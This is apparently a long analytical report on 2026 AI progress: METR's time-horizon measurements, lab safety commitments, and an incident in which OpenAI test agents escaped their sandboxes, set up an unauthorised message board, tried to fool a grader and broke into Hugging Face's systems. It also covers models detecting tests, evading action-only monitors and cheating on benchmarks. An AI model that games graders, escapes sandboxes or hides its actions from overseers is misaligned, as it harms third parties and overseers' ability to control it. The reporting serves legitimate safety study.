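Anthropic's experience suggests that such a rule can lead a developer to build safeguards that are affordable and nearly ready. Because the deadline was tied to the next model, the people building classifiers could ask for staff and computing power, and managers could not treat the work as optional. The Superalignment team was promised resources, but no rule would have stopped a product launch if they failed to arrive.

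A lab is much less likely to keep a voluntary promise to pause when a lot of safety work is unfinished, because the pause would be longer. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lab loses 10 units of business and competitive position for each month of delay, and would lose 25 units of trust, staff and reputation by breaking the promise. It would accept a two-month delay and lose 20 units, but it would rewrite the promise to avoid losing 120 units over a year. The monthly loss also grows as models become more valuable and rivals get closer, while the loss from breaking the promise may not grow.

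Publishing the rule still has some value, because outsiders can notice changes. METR could dispute the August report only because Anthropic had published a threshold and let METR see the private figures. The stock market listing added legal pressure, since American law makes companies liable for materially misleading statements to investors, and those statements stay on the record even if Anthropic rewrites its policy. This liability may help explain why the plainest account of the threshold appeared in a prospectus.

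The procedure for amendments could also be stronger. The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. A change can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. If Anthropic needed the Trust's consent and had to give several months' notice before weakening the rules, it could still change its mind, but employees, customers and governments would have time to respond before it trained the next model under the weaker rules.

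## METR's measurements of how fast AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's statements to investors in November 2026 about AI-accelerated progress relied on forecasts that outsiders could not check. The best outside evidence comes from the evaluation organisation METR. That month, METR published an update on what public models can do and an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its own models. Both help assess whether capabilities are growing fast, which is the first premise of the safety concern, and whether that growth is speeding up.

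### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In these invented results, a model attempts 30 tasks at each of five lengths.

| Time a skilled person needs | Tasks solved | Success rate | Odds of success |
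|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 of 30 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 20 of 30 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 15 of 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 10 of 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 6 of 30 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds halve whenever the tasks double in length, so the results lie exactly on the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, which is 4 hours. Real results scatter around the curve, and success can fall more or less steeply as tasks get longer, so METR has to estimate the steepness too. The 4 hours are the time a person needs, and the model may need only minutes. The same model has an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5, the example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

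The human completion times are a weak point in METR's measurements. METR averages only the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, even when few people tried the task or when nobody finished it and METR had to estimate the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

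This pattern makes sense, because mismeasuring every task's time by the same factor would change all the horizons by that factor but not their growth rate. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would record those tasks as shorter than they are and so understate progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

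### The November update

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new estimates, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable fraction of the labs' compute spending.

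The slowdown had not begun by November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The best horizon in March 2025, 20 months earlier, was about one hour, which implies a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This is only a rough check, because the 1-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different tasks.

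The time horizon measured for any single model is much less reliable than the trend. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR noted that the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in the suite, so few were left to show where it starts to fail. The suite also had very few long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long they take humans instead of timing people. Replacing these tasks is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the new tasks might be too easy for models within a year.

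Many important tasks also have no answer that a program can check. METR therefore added some tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models may be improving later on such tasks rather than reaching a fixed limit. But designing evaluations is safety work, so the result is a reason to doubt that AI is already speeding up safety research as much as coding.

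### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model one unit better scores 73 percent, and a model two units better scores 88 percent. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores together. On its scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025.

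Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, though by only 40 percent. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. AI systems did little AI research at the time, so capabilities can accelerate without recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs had targeted and where a program can check the answers.

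### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic used the company's own version of this index. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa points out, neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

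METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting the limit to well-specified tasks. The comparison period began around the time of the acceleration Epoch found, so the new speed-up added to an already faster pace.

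The estimate depends heavily on the method.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz observes that the released models alone could be read as showing one big jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as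 before also fits quite well. That is still a large acceleration, but it leaves less to attribute to AI assistance.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life" that this might change soon.

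According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment supported the estimate of about double the earlier pace.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe the kinds of evidence in a table. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

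Readers can therefore examine the index and argue about how to fit a line to it, as dprkay did, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are redacted. That attribution matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a speed-up caused by AI could produce better AI that speeds up research further, whereas one caused by a few good ideas could fade. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is also redacted.

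METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which could have tested the company's figure of 6 percent for safety research. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. This gives an evaluator a reason to be gentle, though METR publicly disputed Anthropic's August risk report on the same day.

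### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling a lab's overall rate of progress requires far more than doubling its researchers' output. In the earlier example, the lab's computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so its effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling that pace requires 81-fold growth. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

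Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress follows the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Researchers would therefore have to work nine times as fast to make algorithms improve three times as fast. Cotra's range for the speedup in labour is four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because fast progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

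The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation would require researchers to work a little more than three times as fast. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, and she calls her estimate very uncertain.

She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their speed-up at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) reported in February that later tools did seem to speed developers up, but that its method had become unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In May, METR discounted an Anthropic staff survey, citing people's poor calibration about their own speed-up.

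Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's assessment implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large under a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that a company would choose over all its human researchers, in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. This is a large change to base mainly on one redacted report about one company, though they still reach a date near the end of 2027 if the recent pace continues and automation adds nothing further.

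### What the labs report about themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the unaided success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

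Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. This estimate is compatible with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions alone, because Claude may have led a smaller share of the most important work.

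In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

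Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI might do a lot of useful research and still only keep progress at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant more recent models. The October report is still better evidence than an interview remark because it gives a measured trend. A doubling at Anthropic therefore does not establish one across the industry.

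### Does capability have a unit?

Claiming that progress has doubled requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. If one student answers six out of ten questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that she is 50 percent better. Similarly, benchmarks can rank models without measuring how much better one is than another.

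Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. That step was larger than all previous AI progress combined when measured in hours, but only a little more than one doubling. Epoch's index avoids this result, but the distances between its scores depend on an assumed S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 97 to 98.5 percent on a benchmark counts as much as going from 50 to 67, because both double the odds. This assumption matters more as models approach full marks, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Pretraining loss, which some propose as the basis for a limit on AI, is no more naturally connected to usefulness than these measures.

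Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. A change in how they do this could alter every trend at once, so the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizons might be a single artefact of benchmark design rather than two independent confirmations that progress sped up.

This objection is a strong one against precise ratios such as 1.9, and it should make people wary of extrapolating any curve to superintelligence. It gives much less reason to think that progress is slow. A model that solves problems its predecessor could not is more capable on any scale. Safety depends on whether models can do particular dangerous things, and researchers don't need an index to record when a model first does one of them.

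### Clean tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic and its sample of human testers as small. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference between benchmark and real-world performance by comparing horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on success rates in their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For September's strongest models, he extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI of about 12 minutes.

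Some of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. The 26.7 hours are an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. METR's testers are new to each task while a lab's staff know their own code, so the same job counts as longer on METR's scale. Staff may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, which makes a high success rate impossible at any task length. But these effects would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI's 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours also puts its agents far below 27 hours. The companies' data are the better guide to what AI can do unaided inside a lab today.

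Naam also argues that real horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, but the evidence for this is less clear. He looks at 80 percent success from June to October. If OpenAI's tasks stayed equally hard and followed the curve in the worked example, the rise from 23 to 46 percent since March means that the 50 percent horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. That is not far from METR's 3.6 months. Models can therefore be much worse at messy work than at clean tasks and still improve at a similar rate. If so, the gap delays a given ability by only a year or two.

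### More code and more progress

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company was not progressing 45 times as fast. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, instant coding would only double the number of projects finished.

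METR's Thomas Kwa has used models of this kind to examine what the growth in code implies for researchers' speed. Kwa reasons that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, even unlimited coding speed could at most double the total amount of code in the example. Kwa concludes from the 45-fold increase that people are using code differently, perhaps by running many more experiments or building tools they once considered not worth the time. Some of the additional code will be valuable, but probably less so per line than what they wrote before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and the code count alone is not enough to determine who is right.

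### Slow effects on society

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to inferring AI's consequences from its capabilities. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings, machines and jobs around it. A method has to become a product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Even if time horizons double every 3.6 months, hospitals will not reorganise at that pace. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

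The argument is persuasive about jobs and economic growth, and it is good news for governance, since slow adoption gives legislators time to see problems and respond. But it applies least to the labs, which work mostly on computers and have few outside rules to satisfy. They can also give a new model to their own staff long before anyone else has it, so it may already have helped build the next model by the time the public gets it. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates METR saw at Anthropic was the day each model became available to most employees.

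## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the state of safety methods in 2026

METR's figures show capabilities growing fast. No index measures whether understanding and control are keeping up, but one sign is whether a lab predicts what its models will do and stops them when the prediction is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI neither predicted this nor stopped it in time.

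### A test of hacking skill

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software so that it could choose safeguards for their release. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. It ran the agents without many of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure what the models could do.

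METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95 percent of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve using the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed after finding a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

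Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the correct flags. But they had read the benchmark's published description and expected an automatic grader to check how they got each flag and disqualify cheats. They spent days trying to fool this grader, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

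The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, then dropped the idea when another objected that this would manipulate a person. But over 90 percent of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours quickly joined the attack. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

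### The damage and how it came to light

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

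The breach was serious, but the companies contained it. That is slight evidence against the premise that mistakes with AI are irreversible, at least for systems this capable.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later it announced the intrusion, which it suspected was the work of an AI agent acting on its own. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face did not learn whose agent it was until the following week. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, so Hugging Face's defences were not solely responsible for ending the attack. Other agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own network until 19 July, when an alert there started an investigation. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its role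 on 21 July.

OpenAI has learned of other incidents from outsiders. Its agents interfered with RubyGems, a library of shared software, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. The Reuters report, republished by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), also describes an earlier approach to Hugging Face that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered in September.

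### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The behaviour began about two months before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's account with Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery and a June alert described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file | None reported |
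| 13 May | Agents take over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probe the site | OpenAI does not detect the probing |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of July's security response do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity | Staff on call let the test continue |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service | The security team repairs the service, and tests resume within days |

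Any one of these could have looked like a minor fault. The security team that repaired the service in July, for instance, treated the problem as a software weakness and did not realise that the agents were organising. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered a response. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers found evidence that the May probing was part of the July attack, so catching it would have helped only if OpenAI had then checked what else its agents were doing.

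Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, The New York Times reported on 29 September. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints the opening of the report. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a fuller summary in Chinese, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged that it needed to move faster.

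The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the emails, and OpenAI's own account confirms the monitoring gap they described. OpenAI had systems that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on these tests. The reported emails suggest that executives knew monitoring was weak and put the release schedule first, as the argument about competition predicts a lab will. They do not show that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

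In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry writes that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI had good evidence of its models' capabilities, but much poorer evidence of what they would do unasked.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get higher rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. It traces the cheating partly to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

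Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 training tasks are impossible. An honest model that solves the other 70 scores 70, while one that also tries to cheat on the impossible tasks, and succeeds a third of the time, scores 80. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the extra 10 points, including the habit of never giving up.

OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. In the example, the reward must be more than a third of a point per task for stopping to score better than cheating, and it has to rise as models get better at cheating. But a high reward can also encourage models to give up on hard tasks. If the reward is half a point and the grader cannot tell a broken task from a hard one, a model with a 40 percent chance of solving a hard task scores better on average by declaring it impossible. The approach therefore works best when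 developers know which tasks are broken, and ExploitGym's creators had only an estimate.

OpenAI also blames the missing safeguards. When it reran the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a method that could have prevented the incident already existed, and OpenAI had not switched it on. However, both results come from tests done in hindsight. OpenAI also improved its monitors during the investigation using lessons from the incident, so the monitors may work less well against new kinds of incidents.

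No outsider has confirmed this explanation. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but its agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards were effective. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining, and might in principle have misled them deliberately. They saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident they would have noticed it.

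CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The security failure seems to have come more from neglect than from ignorance, because the company had better tools than the ones it used. The alignment failure is stronger evidence that understanding of AI models lags behind their capabilities, because OpenAI had trained these models itself and still did not know how readily they would join an attack.

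### Evidence that the problem is wider

Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their advanced models escaped test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge, according to 凤凰网. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against the intentions of their developers or users. OpenAI has the most known cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, blames the company's poor safeguards and careless training, but does not think other companies are much better. The number of known cases is a poor way to rank companies, because it also depends on how hard each one looks and how much it publishes. But since several labs have had the same trouble, one company's carelessness cannot fully explain it.

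Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Awareness of a test can evidently also make behaviour worse. The July agents knew they were in a test, thought constantly about its grader and attacked a company that many of them recognised as real and off limits.

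Paul Christiano, the OpenAI nonprofit director who helped pioneer training from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

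The Hugging Face incident supports the second half of that worry about as directly as a single case can. A takeover would also require a system capable enough that controlling its graders, and the people behind them, was a surer way to get a high score than doing the work. The agents moved slightly in this direction. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the grader, and 66 had a broader interest in credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. But they were trying to pass a test, they often got in one another's way, and METR saw little sign that they tried to deceive people. Three years is also a short time for the remaining steps, though it is not absurd given that time horizons are doubling every few months.

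### Evidence that safety methods are improving

Anthropic has sharply reduced one kind of misbehaviour in its models. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is also more capable, so greater capability does not have to bring more of this misbehaviour.

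At least part of the fall probably reflects a real improvement, although suspicion of being tested could in theory explain all of it. A model with Mythos 5's rate of 39 percent that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test would score 3.1 percent overall if it were suspicious in 92 percent of scenarios. The British figure of 96 percent, though from a different test, shows that suspicion can be that common. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than its other recent models, and one of those, Opus 5.5, scored almost as low, at 3.3 percent.

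Cheating also varies enormously between models. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

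The two strongest public models cheated least, the opposite of what one would expect if training for high scores inevitably produced cheating and stronger models were better at it. The results suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating when they try. They may also reflect training on similar scenarios, and a model that cheated too subtly for the test to catch would still score well.

A more general reason for optimism is OpenAI's 2023 argument that it is better for failures to happen early, while systems are weak enough for people to stop. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", and it did lead to changes. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable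 as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests where they can use software tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The incident also helped change Dario Amodei's mind about slowing down.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review then found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. This time the company paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI seems to be slowly learning from its mistakes, but the tracker does not test agents under conditions similar to those in July.

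Learning this way depends on noticing small failures. OpenAI had at least five warning signs between May and July and learned little from them until another company suffered a major breach.

### From today's tests to stronger systems

A low rate of misbehaviour in single runs says little about large groups of agents. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board. In a batch of 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is

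1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

In July, one agent's request for help started the main board, and most of the agents that spent time there later joined the attack. A test of agents working alone would have missed how likely they were to join in, because it would have measured only the small chance that an agent starts trouble itself. Evaluators could test groups instead, which would be much more expensive, but labs already run more agents together than most tests do.

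Today's tests are good at comparing models under the same conditions, and at proving that a danger exists when a model does something harmful. A clean result is harder to extend to the next generation of models, which may recognise tests more reliably, find new ways to cheat, or work on tasks for days instead of hours. Anthropic's results are reassuring only about the behaviour its researchers thought to measure in the models they tested.

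Monitoring could make up for some of this, because it catches bad behaviour in real use without having to predict it. But OpenAI's main remedy depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and the UK institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded detection more often than earlier ones if the monitor saw only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so OpenAI may have adopted its best safeguard just as that safeguard is starting to weaken.

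## The 2026 calls from inside the labs to slow down

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of frontier labs asked the American government to help find ways to slow AI down. By early December, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for limits on how fast or how far their companies' technology could advance, and two of the companies' most senior scientists were arguing publicly about what such a limit should measure.

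### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the government to back an international push for "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warns that using AI to do AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

The employees want society to have "the option to buy time", but they do not ask any lab to stop or slow down, and they set no threshold, date or length of time. They want working tools in place first, and leave open whether anybody should use them. The 2023 open letter, by contrast, asked labs to stop before anyone knew how to check that they had.

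The signatories include Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Dawn Song of Meta, whose evaluation work includes ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its agents broke out, also signed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development".

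The signers' careers depend on AI progress and many of them know what their labs have not released, so their worry carries more weight than a petition by outsiders. But the request is mild and signing it carries little risk, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers would accept a slowdown at their own company.

John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate, meaning that each lab knows the others see the need too, and knows that they know it. In the version of the two-lab game where both labs racing and both labs slowing are stable outcomes, which one occurs depends on what each lab expects of the other. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

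### Amodei's two reasons

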